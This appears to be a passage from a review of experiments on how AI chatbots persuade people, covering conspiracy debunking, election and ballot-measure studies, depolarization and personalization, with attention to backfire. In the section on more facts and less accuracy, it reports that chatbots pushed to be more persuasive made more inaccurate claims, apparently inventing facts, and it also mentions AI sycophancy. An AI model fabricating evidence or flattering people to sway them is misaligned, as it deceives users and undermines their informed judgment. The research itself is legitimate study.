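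The effect was also larger where the evidence was stronger. An AI search tool rated the truth of each participant's theory, and 906 people in the first experiment held one rated false or mostly false. Among them, belief fell by about 13.4 points in the baseline dialogue, compared with 11.0 among all participants. In the version without facts, their belief fell by 2.9 points, slightly less than among all participants.

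Belief fell on average for 16 of the 18 groups of theories that the researchers identified across both experiments. It rose by 0.6 points among 17 people who named MK Ultra and by 5.6 points among 14 people who believed that COVID vaccines cause widespread serious side effects. The vaccine result is weak evidence of backfire because the sample was small and there was no control group. In the second experiment, which had a control group, the effect did not differ significantly between theories.

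Costello and colleagues suggest that humans might persuade as well as an AI if they could supply comparable evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) is consistent with this. The AI in that research was more persuasive than elite debaters, and coaching the debaters did not close the gap. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI's messages to about the length and speed of a human's. Even the short replies in the conspiracy experiment came to 588 words per conversation, so they were probably well above the length at which brevity starts to reduce persuasion.

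Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, accepts the importance of the original study but disputes its theoretical implications. He told Science News, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, that the longings behind conspiracy beliefs remain after the conversation, and compared the theories to junk food that leaves people hungry. The 2026 experiments don't resolve his objection, because they tested what lowers belief in a conspiracy theory and did not measure the needs that might lead someone to adopt another. They do show that belief in a conspiracy theory can weaken without any attempt to meet those needs.

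### Trust in AI

If people changed their beliefs because they defer to a machine, those who distrust AI should barely change theirs. In pooled data from the three experiments, the effect rose from 10.7 points among people low in trust to 14.1 at average trust and 17.4 at one standard deviation above average. If this linear trend held to the bottom of the seven-step trust scale, about three steps below average, the effect would still be 7 or 8 points.

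The strength of this pattern is uncertain. The effect grew by 3.0 points for each step of trust in the first 2024 experiment, 2.0 in the second and 1.2 in the 2026 replication, where the true increase may have been zero. The differences between these estimates could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues corrected the data from two of the three experiments in September 2026, and the pooled analysis does not include exactly the same number of people as the corrected files. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of persuasive AI in realistic scenarios, found no relationship between trust in AI and how far people were persuaded.

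People may give more weight to what an AI tells them if they trust it. Some participants whose belief did not fall rejected the source outright, and one wrote, "I have zero trust in AI". But distrust appears to shrink the effect without reversing it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found comparable reductions in belief when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

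Costello and colleagues also list the AI's apparent neutrality among the features they removed. This is slightly overstated, because they told participants in every version of the first experiment that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental", and they never introduced an AI as biased.

### Conversation and friendliness

A single message, with no chance to reply, lowered belief by 11.8 points. After subtracting the drift in the control group, this was about 79% of the effect of the full dialogue, with an interval from 58% to 101%. The dialogue was probably somewhat more effective, but the advantage may not come from the exchange of messages, because the dialogue also gave participants more evidence. It contained 44 factual claims on average, compared with 19 in the single message.

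*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations about British policy issues were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static 200-word message. The advantage was smaller in the conspiracy experiment, about 28%, possibly because the single message there already answered the reasons the participant had given. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between one-off messages and conversations, but it included only eight results for messages and four for conversations, too few to detect a modest difference.

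Friendliness seems to matter even less. When the researchers told the AI only to inform people, it did far less to build rapport, yet belief fell as much as in the baseline. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found something similar in spoken conversations, where an AI's sycophancy (its tendency to flatter and agree) was not associated with how far people's opinions changed. However, the AI validated the speaker in at least 94% of those conversations, so there were few without validation to compare them with.

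### Friends, earlier arguments and importance

The dialogue lowered belief by 13.8 points more than the control chat among people who had heard few counterarguments, and by 12.4 points more among those who had heard many, a difference that could easily be chance. If evidence causes the change, the effect should be clearly smaller among people who have already heard the counterarguments, since the AI has less to teach them.

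This result fits poorly with the evidence explanation. Costello and colleagues suggest that the arguments people meet in daily life are mostly generic, while the AI's are detailed and respond to the person. That is plausible, but they measured only how much counterargument people remembered hearing, not whether the AI's arguments were new to them. The smaller effect among people who had found earlier counterarguments weak might mean that these people had heard poor ones, that they dismiss counterarguments in general, or that their theories were nearer the truth.

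People might hold on to a belief their friends share because they could lose some standing with those friends by giving it up. The dialogue worked somewhat less well for people whose friends and family mostly shared their belief, but the difference was not significant. The single message was significantly weaker for these people, with an effect of 6.0 points, compared with 13.3 points for people whose friends and family mostly did not share the belief.

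The pattern was similar for the importance of a belief. A single message lowered belief by 14.6 points among people who cared less about their theory and by 6.7 among those who cared more. With the full dialogue, the gap was smaller and not significant. The second 2024 experiment had also found a significantly smaller effect for important beliefs, so the difference is probably real.

These results suggest that conversation may help most with the beliefs people hold dearest, perhaps because people can raise objections that a single message leaves unanswered. But this is tentative, because the dialogue and the single message did not differ significantly in how much importance or friends mattered. Average belief did not rise in any of these groups.

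In the first 2024 experiment, the debunking and control groups rated their own open-mindedness almost identically. If being persuaded had made people see themselves as more open-minded, the debunking group should have rated itself higher.

### Calling the conversation a debate

Among the versions tested, the debate framing comes closest to an openly adversarial setting. Its 131 participants read the usual introduction plus two sentences telling them that they would be debating the AI about their belief and that "each of you will try to persuade the other regarding the truth".

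Belief fell by 11.9 points, with an interval from 8.0 to 15.7. The fall could plausibly have been anywhere from 3.6 points smaller to 4.9 points larger than in the baseline. Dropout after starting was also similar, at 4 of 135 people compared with 12 of 345 in the baseline. If knowing that they were in a debate had made believers more resistant, belief should have fallen far less, or risen.

The change was mild, however. The AI received the same instructions as in the baseline and behaved similarly, writing 1,262 words per conversation instead of 1,226. Participants still read that it was neutral and non-judgmental. They expected a debate, but the AI tried to persuade them patiently and courteously. An AI that mocked them or tried to score points might have had a different effect. The researchers also did not measure reactance, so some participants may have felt irritated and changed their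 minds anyway.

Two other studies compared debate with gentler formats, though they measured feelings towards political opponents rather than belief in a particular claim. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people debated or discussed politics with an AI partner. The researchers had expected debate to backfire among people who defended their own view, but found no significant difference between the two formats in that group. Among people who had to argue against their own view, discussion narrowed the gap between their feelings towards their own side and the other side more than debate did (d = 0.26). *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) found no net harm from structured student debates whose rules rewarded good arguments and understanding the other side. It also cites earlier work in which debating entrenched people's attitudes.

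The conspiracy debate was one-sided, unlike paired AI advocacy. Each participant debated a single AI, which argued against a theory the participant already believed. No second AI defended the theory, so participants had to make any case for it themselves.

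## Experiments on policy views and candidate choice

Politics is a harder test than the conspiracy experiments, in which the AI was usually arguing for the truth. Two voters can accept the same facts about a tax cut and still disagree about whether it was wise because they care about different things. An AI can usually find true facts in favour of either view. Voters also have party loyalties, and one who hears a chatbot praise the rival candidate may feel that it is attacking his own side. The backfire that Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 occurred among conservatives who read corrections of a Republican president's claims.

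Policy questions and candidate choices have no agreed right answer, so researchers can randomly assign each participant to an AI that argues for a position or one that argues against it. Each conversation is still one-sided.

### The 2024 presidential election

The best-known experiments of this kind are by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people completed the first experiment, 1,259 of whom preferred Kamala Harris and 1,047 Donald Trump. They rated their preference from 0 (strong Harris) to 100 (strong Trump), and their chance of voting on a similar scale. About half then chose the policy issue that mattered most to them, and the others chose a personal quality, such as integrity or experience. Participants wrote why it mattered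 and how the candidates differed on it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Harris or Trump and could search the internet before replying.

The researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental, and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They disclosed the AI's real instructions only at the end. Nature Asia (2025), a news site of the journal's publisher, reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, but the paper's description of the American procedure contradicts this. Voters who think they are talking to a neutral AI have less reason to feel pushed, so the experiment may understate the reactance an openly campaigning AI would provoke.

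*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), an account from Cornell University, where some of the researchers work, reports that in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Conversations about personality had less effect. From the paper's regression results, the gap between people who talked to the pro-Trump AI and those who talked to the pro-Harris AI works out at about 3.8 points after a policy conversation and 1.9 points after one about personality.

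Preferences changed mainly among people who disagreed with the AI. Among people who already agreed with it, the main effect was on how likely they said they were to vote. Trump supporters rated their chance of voting 2.6 points higher after talking to the pro-Trump AI, and Harris supporters rated theirs 2.4 points higher after talking to the pro-Harris AI.

Backlash could also show up in turnout, since an irritated voter might become more determined to vote for the candidate he already preferred. Trump supporters' stated chance of voting rose by 0.2 points after they talked to the pro-Harris AI, and Harris supporters' rose by 0.4 points after they talked to the pro-Trump AI, but neither change was statistically significant. However, at least half of the participants had started at 100%, so they could not report an increase.

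The American experiment had no group that chatted with the AI about something unrelated. Its firmest result is the gap between people who talked to the pro-Trump AI and people who talked to the pro-Harris AI, which averaged 2.9 points across all conversations (interval 2.0 to 3.7). The gap shows that the AIs influenced people, but it cannot rule out backfire by itself. Suppose the pro-Trump AI pushed Harris voters 1 point further towards Harris, while the pro-Harris AI pushed similar voters 4 points further. The gap would still be 3 points in the expected direction, although the pro-Trump AI had backfired.

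On average, opponents moved towards the AI's candidate from before to after the conversation, though some of that movement may be drift. The 1.5-point shift among Harris voters is about as large as the fall in belief that Costello and colleagues saw after an unrelated chat in their 2026 replication. The 3.9-point shift among Trump voters is harder to explain as drift.

Waldron describes the 3.9 points as roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary that Nature published alongside the paper, makes a similar comparison. But researchers tested those advertisements on different people in different elections, and a conversation takes more of a voter's time and attention than an advertisement. A fair comparison would randomly assign people in the same study to a conversation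 or an advertisement.

### How much remained after a month

Lin and colleagues contacted the participants again more than a month later, and 84% responded. The researchers estimated that 34% of the immediate change in candidate preference remained (interval 23% to 44%). If everyone who did not respond had gone back to their original view, the figure would be 25%.

Costello and colleagues used this method for the follow-up after the Kirk assassination, and it has the same weakness here because it does not rely on random assignment. Lin and colleagues argue that confounding is unlikely because the first two ratings were only about eight minutes apart, leaving little time for anything else to change a person's mind. The short gap addresses concerns about outside events, but it does not fully account for the possibility that some people are easier to sway.

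A direct comparison of the two groups at the follow-up does rely on random assignment. The gap between them was about a quarter of its original size, less than a point, and not significantly different from zero. The exception was the share of people who said they would vote for Harris, which was still 3 percentage points higher in the pro-Harris group, with no corresponding difference in the share who would vote for Trump. Lin and colleagues correctly point out that a reduced effect is hard to detect in a smaller sample, but the durability of these shifts is still much less certain than in the original conspiracy experiments.

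### Canada, Poland and arguments without facts

The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants). In Canada the AI argued for either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland for either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The gap between the two groups was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland, over three times the gap in the American experiment.

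Waldron reports that the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Across everyone in a group, including people who already supported the AI's candidate, the average movement from the starting point was only about 5 points. Both figures can be right. If opponents moved by about 10 points and supporters, who were already near the end of the scale, hardly moved, a group with equal numbers of each would move by about 5 points on average.

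American voters may have moved less because they had already made up their minds about two very familiar candidates. The experiments also differed in timing and in the AI models used, so this is only a plausible explanation. In Canada, the effects of OpenAI's GPT, the Chinese model DeepSeek and Meta's Llama did not clearly differ.

Some of the Canadian and Polish participants talked to an AI instructed to avoid facts, evidence and reasoning. One of these AIs compared Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through rough water and then to a skilled gardener. The table shows how far people moved towards the AI's candidate, on the 100-point scale, between their first and second ratings.

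| The AI argued for | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Carney (Canada) | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Trzaskowski (Poland) | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Nawrocki (Poland) | 5.2 | 0.4 |

Without facts, the AI lost at least half its effect in every case, much as it did in the conspiracy experiments. In the American conversations, the researchers also rated the AI's use of 27 persuasive strategies. According to Vargiu and Nai, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of a change in preference.

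One Polish result looks like backfire. Nawrocki supporters who talked to the pro-Nawrocki AI that argued without facts moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski (interval 0.9 to 5.7), and Lin and colleagues write that the AI caused this. They may be right, since a vague and flowery case for a candidate could make his supporters wonder whether there is a better one. But the figure is a change from before to after, with no comparison group that received no argument. People who start close to 100 have more room to fall than to rise, and the researchers give this explanation for a similar drop in some Polish participants' stated chance of voting. The subgroup can have included only about a hundred people. Theories of backlash also predict it among a message's opponents, and these participants already supported Nawrocki.

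The researchers used an AI model to check the chatbots' statements, after validating its judgments against those of professional fact-checkers. Most claims were accurate, but the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. A pro-Trump passage with a story about a Las Vegas mother whose son had benefited from a school voucher scored 20 out of 100 for accuracy, while a pro-Harris passage that presented old climate proposals as current ones scored 44.

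### A ballot measure with a control group

In a smaller experiment, the researchers surveyed about 500 people on Question 4, a 2024 proposal in Massachusetts to legalise certain psychedelic drugs. Participants rated their support from 0 (strongly no) to 100 (strongly yes). This experiment did include a control chat for people with strong views, so it can directly test for backfire among them.

- **Strong opponents**, who started below 20, talked either to an AI arguing for a yes vote or to the control AI. The 50 who met the pro-legalisation AI ended 14.8 points more favourable than the 49 in the control group (interval 6.0 to 23.7).
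- **Strong supporters**, who started above 80, talked either to an AI arguing for a no vote or to the control AI. The 107 who met the AI arguing against legalisation ended 5.6 points less favourable than the 102 in the control group (interval 2.3 to 8.9).
- **Everyone in between** talked to an AI that argued for one side or the other, with no control group. Those who heard the case for yes ended 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case for no.

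The AI therefore moved both committed groups towards its own position. Their views on legalising drugs in general moved in the same direction, by 7.6 points among opponents and 4.1 among supporters, but these results were not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Attitudes to cannabis did not clearly change. There is no sign that people hardened their views on related questions, as they might have if they had resented the argument.

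These effects are the largest in the paper. Psychedelics divide people by party less sharply than a presidential election does, and many participants may not have thought much about the question before. The pattern across the experiments fits the idea that loyalty makes people harder to persuade without pushing them in the opposite direction. However, this is a comparison between studies, and none of them deliberately varied loyalty. As in the conspiracy experiments, some participants' views could also have hardened undetected because their answers were already at the end of the scale.

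### Trust, feelings and irritation among voters

After the conversation, the American questionnaire covered how well the AI had answered people's questions and how much they had learned. It also repeated earlier questions about trust in AI and feelings towards Democrats and Republicans. It included no question about whether the AI had annoyed or pressured people.

Trust in AI differed by only 0.2 points between people who talked to the pro-Trump AI and those who talked to the pro-Harris AI. This is weak evidence about whether people came to distrust an AI that opposed them. If Trump supporters lost 5 points of trust after the pro-Harris AI, and Harris supporters lost 5 points after the pro-Trump AI, the two losses would nearly cancel out. A better test would compare people whose AI agreed with them to people whose AI did not, but the paper's supplement does not report this comparison for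 trust. The Canadian and Polish analyses of trust also compare the two candidates' AIs, and show no difference.

The dropout figures have the same limitation. In the American experiment, 6% of the 2,457 people who answered the opening questions did not finish. Dropout was no higher with one candidate's AI than with the other's, but that does not show whether people were more likely to leave when the AI opposed them.

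There is better evidence on feelings towards the other side. In the American experiment, neither AI changed how people felt about the two parties. In Canada, people who talked to the AI supporting Carney, the Liberal leader, felt 2.2 points warmer towards the Liberals than people who talked to the AI supporting Poilievre, the Conservative leader. Those who talked to the pro-Poilievre AI felt 3.9 points warmer towards the Conservatives than those who talked to the pro-Carney AI. This second gap was largest among people who started out cold towards the Conservatives. If the pro-Poilievre AI had caused a backlash among them, the gap should have been smallest in that group, or reversed.

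The Polish experiment measured feelings towards the candidates' voters, which is closer to the hostility between ordinary citizens that worries researchers. People felt warmer towards a candidate's voters after an AI had argued for that candidate than after an AI had argued for his rival, by 5.1 points for Trzaskowski voters and 4.5 points for Nawrocki voters.

In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian data, people who trusted AI more were also persuaded more, and trust in AI mattered more than any other characteristic the researchers examined. In Poland, age mattered most, and older people were persuaded less.

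### More facts and less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested whether an AI that supplies more facts persuades more, as it should if facts are what change people's minds. The researchers, including a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain hold more than 91,000 conversations about 707 political issues with 19 language models, from small open-source systems to OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-3.

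In Vargiu and Nai's summary of the effect sizes, each tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model raised its persuasive effect by about 1.6 percentage points. Additional training aimed at persuasion mattered more, making some models up to 50% more effective. In one such method, a second model predicted which of several possible replies would persuade best. Personalising the messages mattered less than either the training or the instructions.

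The most effective instruction was to pack the arguments with as many facts as possible. Combining every technique shifted people's views by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who had disagreed with the AI at the start. (David Rand, a senior member of the team, gives the second figure as 25 in Waldron's account.) The larger shift among people who disagreed is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong pressure makes opponents dig in, though they also had more room on the scale to move towards the AI.

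The techniques that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate, and the models that gave the most information made the most errors. Rand suspects that a model pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, he said, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

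Inaccuracy could lead to delayed backlash. A person who later learns that an AI invented some of its evidence has a good reason to distrust it, and might discount its accurate arguments as well. These results cover the accuracy of the AI's claims and people's opinions straight after a conversation, before most people would have had a chance to check those claims.

The conspiracy experiments found no relation between the number of factual claims in a conversation and the fall in belief, which seems to conflict with the British result. The results may differ because a conspiracy believer usually has a few specific reasons for a theory, and answering those may be enough, whereas someone with a loose opinion on one of 707 policy issues may be hearing many of the arguments for the first time. The British researchers randomly assigned the instruction to use more facts, while Costello and colleagues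 counted the claims afterwards, so the British result is the stronger evidence on whether the number of facts matters.

### Pressing people or drawing them out

Nyhan and Reifler suggested that backfire happens because people argue mentally against unwelcome information. If so, a gentler approach should work better than a direct one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with Americans in May 2024, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. The first, with 1,862 people, was about immigration, and the second, with 1,819, was about teachers' personal and political views in the classroom.

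GPT-4 tried to persuade four groups of participants to change their positions, using a different method for each, and two control groups received no such persuasion. One group read a single generic message, and another read a single message tailored to the personal information they had given in the survey. A third had a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued with them directly. The fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the interviewer helps people find reasons for change in their own experience instead of confronting them with unwelcome information.

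Argyle and colleagues expected the motivational interview to work best and the generic message to work least well. All four approaches moved people towards the AI's position, by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average, and none was clearly better than the generic message, though the experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points. If direct argument had provoked much resistance, the interview should have had a visible advantage over it, so the result is indirect evidence that reactance did little to reduce the AI's influence. The messages also avoided explicit cues about which party or group was speaking. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that strong cues of that kind can prevent persuasion, so an AI that argued on behalf of a party might persuade people less.

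The researchers also measured democratic reciprocity, which is the willingness to see opposing views as reasonable and deserving of respect while still disagreeing with them. The persuasive messages had weaker and inconsistent effects on it. People moved closer to their opponents on the issue but generally did not come to respect them more. A change of opinion is therefore poor evidence of greater goodwill. Likewise, when a study measures only opinions and finds no backfire, that is poor evidence that goodwill was unharmed.

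### Moving people towards the middle

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), a discussion paper from the German economic research institute ZEW, reports two preregistered experiments in which an AI tried to move American liberals and conservatives towards the middle of a seven-point scale. The AI had a separate fact-checked list of arguments for each group.

In December 2024, 811 participants talked to GPT-4o for up to six minutes about American support for Ukraine. Those who talked to the depolarizing AI ended about 20 percentage points less polarized than the control group, and the AI was equally effective with liberals and conservatives. To see whether the change lasted, Walter sent the same people a seemingly unrelated survey about a month later, using a different account name and design, which made them less likely to repeat their earlier answers to please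 him. Only 70% took part, so the evidence that the change lasted is weaker than if everyone had returned, but the difference was still statistically significant.

The control group may have inflated the measured effect. Walter calls the control chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to make people feel validated and leave "with stronger confidence in their chosen stance". If it succeeded, some people in the control group may have become more extreme, and the 20-point effect would include that movement as well as the pull towards the middle.

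The second experiment, in August 2025, was about whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants each year. Participants talked to the AI, talked to another participant who held the opposing view, or read the arguments as plain text. The human persuaders saw the same arguments as the AI and would earn a dollar if they changed their partner's opinion. All three methods reduced polarization by about 10 percentage points, with no significant differences among them.

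That figure is the change in people's answers from before to after persuasion, because every group received some form of it. Walter also excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, so part of the 10-point change is probably drift towards the middle. The comparison among the three methods is more reliable, because that drift should affect them equally.

Walter measured feelings in more ways than most studies did. In the Ukraine experiment, participants rated their feelings towards someone with a very different opinion and said whether such people shared their moral values. The AI had little effect on most of these measures, but participants reported understanding the other side better. In the immigration experiment, only the AI increased participants' sense that they shared moral values with opponents. None of the methods changed how much of a dollar participants gave to someone from the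 other side, the only measure that cost them money.

Walter's experiments asked about enjoyment and trust but did not focus on irritation. People enjoyed the AI conversation more than the alternatives and felt that it addressed their concerns better. Neither feeling predicted a change of opinion after he accounted for learning and trust. People who reported learning something new, or seeing familiar information in a new light, changed their opinions more, especially if they trusted the source. Walter warns that this analysis is correlational.

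### Human persuaders

In Walter's experiment, the AI did no better than ordinary people given a small bonus, but both had the same list of arguments, which removed much of the AI's advantage in knowledge. The AI that beat elite debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also lost its lead once the researchers limited the length and speed of its messages. If persuasion depends on the amount of relevant argument, that would explain both results and the British finding on packing in facts.

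Comparing AI with human persuaders is relevant to backlash because it shows whether people react differently to a machine. In Walter's experiment, participants changed their views about as much after talking with a person as with an AI, and they liked the conversation with the AI better. But the human persuaders were told not to reveal their goal, so participants were not comparing an AI with a person who openly tried to change their minds.

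### A claim of backfire over defence spending

In one experiment in this group, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) do claim to have found backfire. For *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, they asked Americans how much the government should spend on defence, on an eight-point scale from "substantially decrease" to "substantially increase". Participants then exchanged at least six messages with one of three GPT-4 Turbo chatbots. One favoured lower spending and stressed domestic needs such as schools and health care, one favoured higher spending, and one was neutral. All three used the same accurate facts about the budget. The researchers wanted to know what happens when an argument appeals to values the listener does not share.

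On average, people's preferences moved in the direction their chatbot favoured. But after reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that a third of conservatives had resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and that more than half of liberals had resisted the one that favoured increases. They write that these people reinforced their original positions. Wise and colleagues suggest that a threat to someone's values may backfire more readily than a factual correction.

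The idea is reasonable, and the experiments on candidates do not refute it, because there the AI built its case around whatever issue or quality the voter had said mattered most. The evidence for it is thin, though, and the researchers describe their study as exploratory. The 336 participants were split among three chatbots and then again by politics, so each percentage is based on a few dozen people. Evidence of backfire would require more liberals to move away from higher spending after talking to the chatbot that favoured it than after talking to the neutral one. More than half is a lot on an eight-point scale, where many people would normally give the same answer twice, so the result is worth repeating with a larger sample and with the comparison fixed in advance.

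The study also lost 178 of its 514 recruits, more than a third, because they had connection errors, sent too few messages or left the survey unfinished. If some of them left out of annoyance, the analysis excluded the people it was meant to detect. The study's evidence on irritation comes from the researchers' reading of the conversations.

Wise and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from an experiment by Fisher and colleagues (2025). People who talked to politically biased models shifted their policy opinions and budget allocations towards the model's side, even when that side went against their own party.

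## Experiments on personalization

An AI can fit its argument to a listener in two ways, and researchers often call both personalization. Suppose a chatbot tries to persuade a shopkeeper that the council should close the high street to cars.

- **Tailoring to reasons** means answering the arguments that the person has just given. The shopkeeper writes that most of her customers are elderly and park outside her door. The chatbot replies that the plan keeps disabled bays at both ends of the street and adds a minibus on market days.
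- **Profile-based personalization** means giving the AI data about the person. Before the shopkeeper types a word, the chatbot knows that she is 58, votes Conservative and owns a small business. It opens with the extra trade that a busy pavement brings, although parking may be the only thing that worries her.

In the debunking dialogues, the model tailored its arguments to the reasons participants gave for their beliefs and received no data on their age, party or personality. We can therefore infer little from the dialogues' success, even with a single tailored message, about whether such data would make the model more persuasive. Researchers have tested that separately.

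### Advertisements and single messages

The first results, from early 2024, suggested that tailoring messages to people's profiles was effective. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT to write iPhone and trainer advertisements to suit different personalities, and appeals for climate action to suit different moral outlooks. Across seven small studies with 1,788 people, 30 of 33 effects ran in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reported that political advertisements also worked better when they matched people's personalities.

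Most of the tests by Matz and colleagues compared an advertisement that fitted the reader with one written for a different kind of person. Only the last study compared personalized advertisements with generic ones. It had 297 participants whose personalities the researchers already knew from earlier surveys. People who first saw a personalized advertisement for a weekend in Rome rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who first saw a generic one, and said they would spend $117 more on the trip. For advertisements for trainers, neither difference was significant.

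These studies measured how persuasive people found a message and how much they said they would pay, not whether their beliefs changed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, varying an AI's conversational style in charity appeals changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured the opinions of 8,587 Americans after randomly assigning them to read nothing (the control group) or one of three kinds of message, each about 200 words long and written by GPT-4. For the untargeted message, GPT-4 received no facts about the reader. For the correctly targeted message, it received one to nine facts, such as the reader's age, religion and party. For the wrongly targeted message, it received facts that did not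 match the reader. The table shows how many points each kind of message added to support for the position, compared with the control group.

| Issue | Untargeted | Correctly targeted | Wrongly targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

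Correct targeting did significantly worse than no targeting on China and NATO, but the average difference was not significant. Judging from the reported P value of 0.226, correct targeting could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better on average. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader did not reliably help either.

Hackenburg and Margetts offer three possible explanations for their null result. The best arguments for a policy may appeal to nearly everyone. GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe. Or it may know a group's average opinion and write to a stereotype, which puts off the many members who do not fit it. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with their critics that one null result with one model and one style of instruction does not show that personalization cannot work. Argyle and colleagues later found no clear advantage for a tailored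 message over a generic one either.

### Debating GPT-4 with and without a profile

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025, Nature Human Behaviour) reports the experiment that did most to support fears about AI and personal data. In it, 900 Americans each debated either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side of a randomly assigned topic, regardless of their own view. The topics ranged from mild to heated. The first version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), lists keeping the penny in circulation among the mild ones and considering race in college admissions among the heated ones. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

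In half of the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to choose more convincing arguments.

People who debated GPT-4 with a profile of them had 81.2% higher odds of ending closer to their opponent's side than people who debated a human without one (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). When the two kinds of opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with a profile was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Compared with the same human baseline, the odds were 21.9% higher for GPT-4 without a profile and 15.7% lower for humans with one, but neither difference was significant. Human debaters had only a few minutes to read the profile and use it in an argument.

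The 81.2% figure combines the advantage of using GPT-4 with the advantage of giving it a profile. Isolating the profile's effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without one. The 2025 article reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (September 2026) attributed that result to a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, and the odds were 48.7% higher with the profile, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The corrected article advises caution in crediting the advantage to personalization. The estimate is still large, but 150 debates in each group were too few to distinguish a large benefit from none.

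Salvi and colleagues also report a "backfire reaction" in every condition except GPT-4 with a profile. On average, participants moved towards the side they had been told to argue and away from their opponent's. This does not meet the definition of backfire, because there was no control group. Participants spent ten minutes arguing for their assigned side and may have persuaded themselves. A group that wrote the same arguments with no opponent would have shown how much of the movement the opponent caused. A person listening to paired AI advocacy would not have to argue for either side, so they would not persuade themselves in this way.

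### Less than half a point in the largest test

The British experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* give the most precise estimate. The researchers randomly decided whether the AI received information about its listener, and compared it with the same AI without that information. They used three methods:

1. In the first study, they added the person's initial rating and written explanation to the AI's instructions. This is advance notice of the person's reasons, not a profile.
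2. In the second study, they trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with the person's rating, explanation and nine further facts, including age, party and trust in AI.
3. In the second and third studies, a second model that had the same information picked the reply it predicted would persuade that person best.

Personalization added 0.43 points on average across the three methods (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalization accounted for less than a twentieth of the effect. Telling the AI to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, both of which are close to personalization, did worse than the instruction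 to be as persuasive as possible.

The 0.43 points from the first method measure only the effect of having the information beforehand, because the AI without it could also respond to whatever the person wrote. The result therefore need not conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where responding to people's reasons appeared to matter a great deal.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers compared personalization with. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with a profile had a clear advantage over human debaters, but not over GPT-4 without one. A comparison with a message meant for somebody else can also mislead. In the results on NATO, the correctly targeted message did almost 5 points better than the wrongly targeted one but almost 3 points worse than the untargeted one. A study that compared only the two targeted messages would have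 reported a large benefit from personalization.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found the same penalty for a mismatch in charity appeals. Personalized messages raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first, while messages personalized for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than both. The paper suggests that a message plainly meant for someone else seems less relevant than a neutral one. The weaker results for mismatched messages are not in themselves evidence of backfire.

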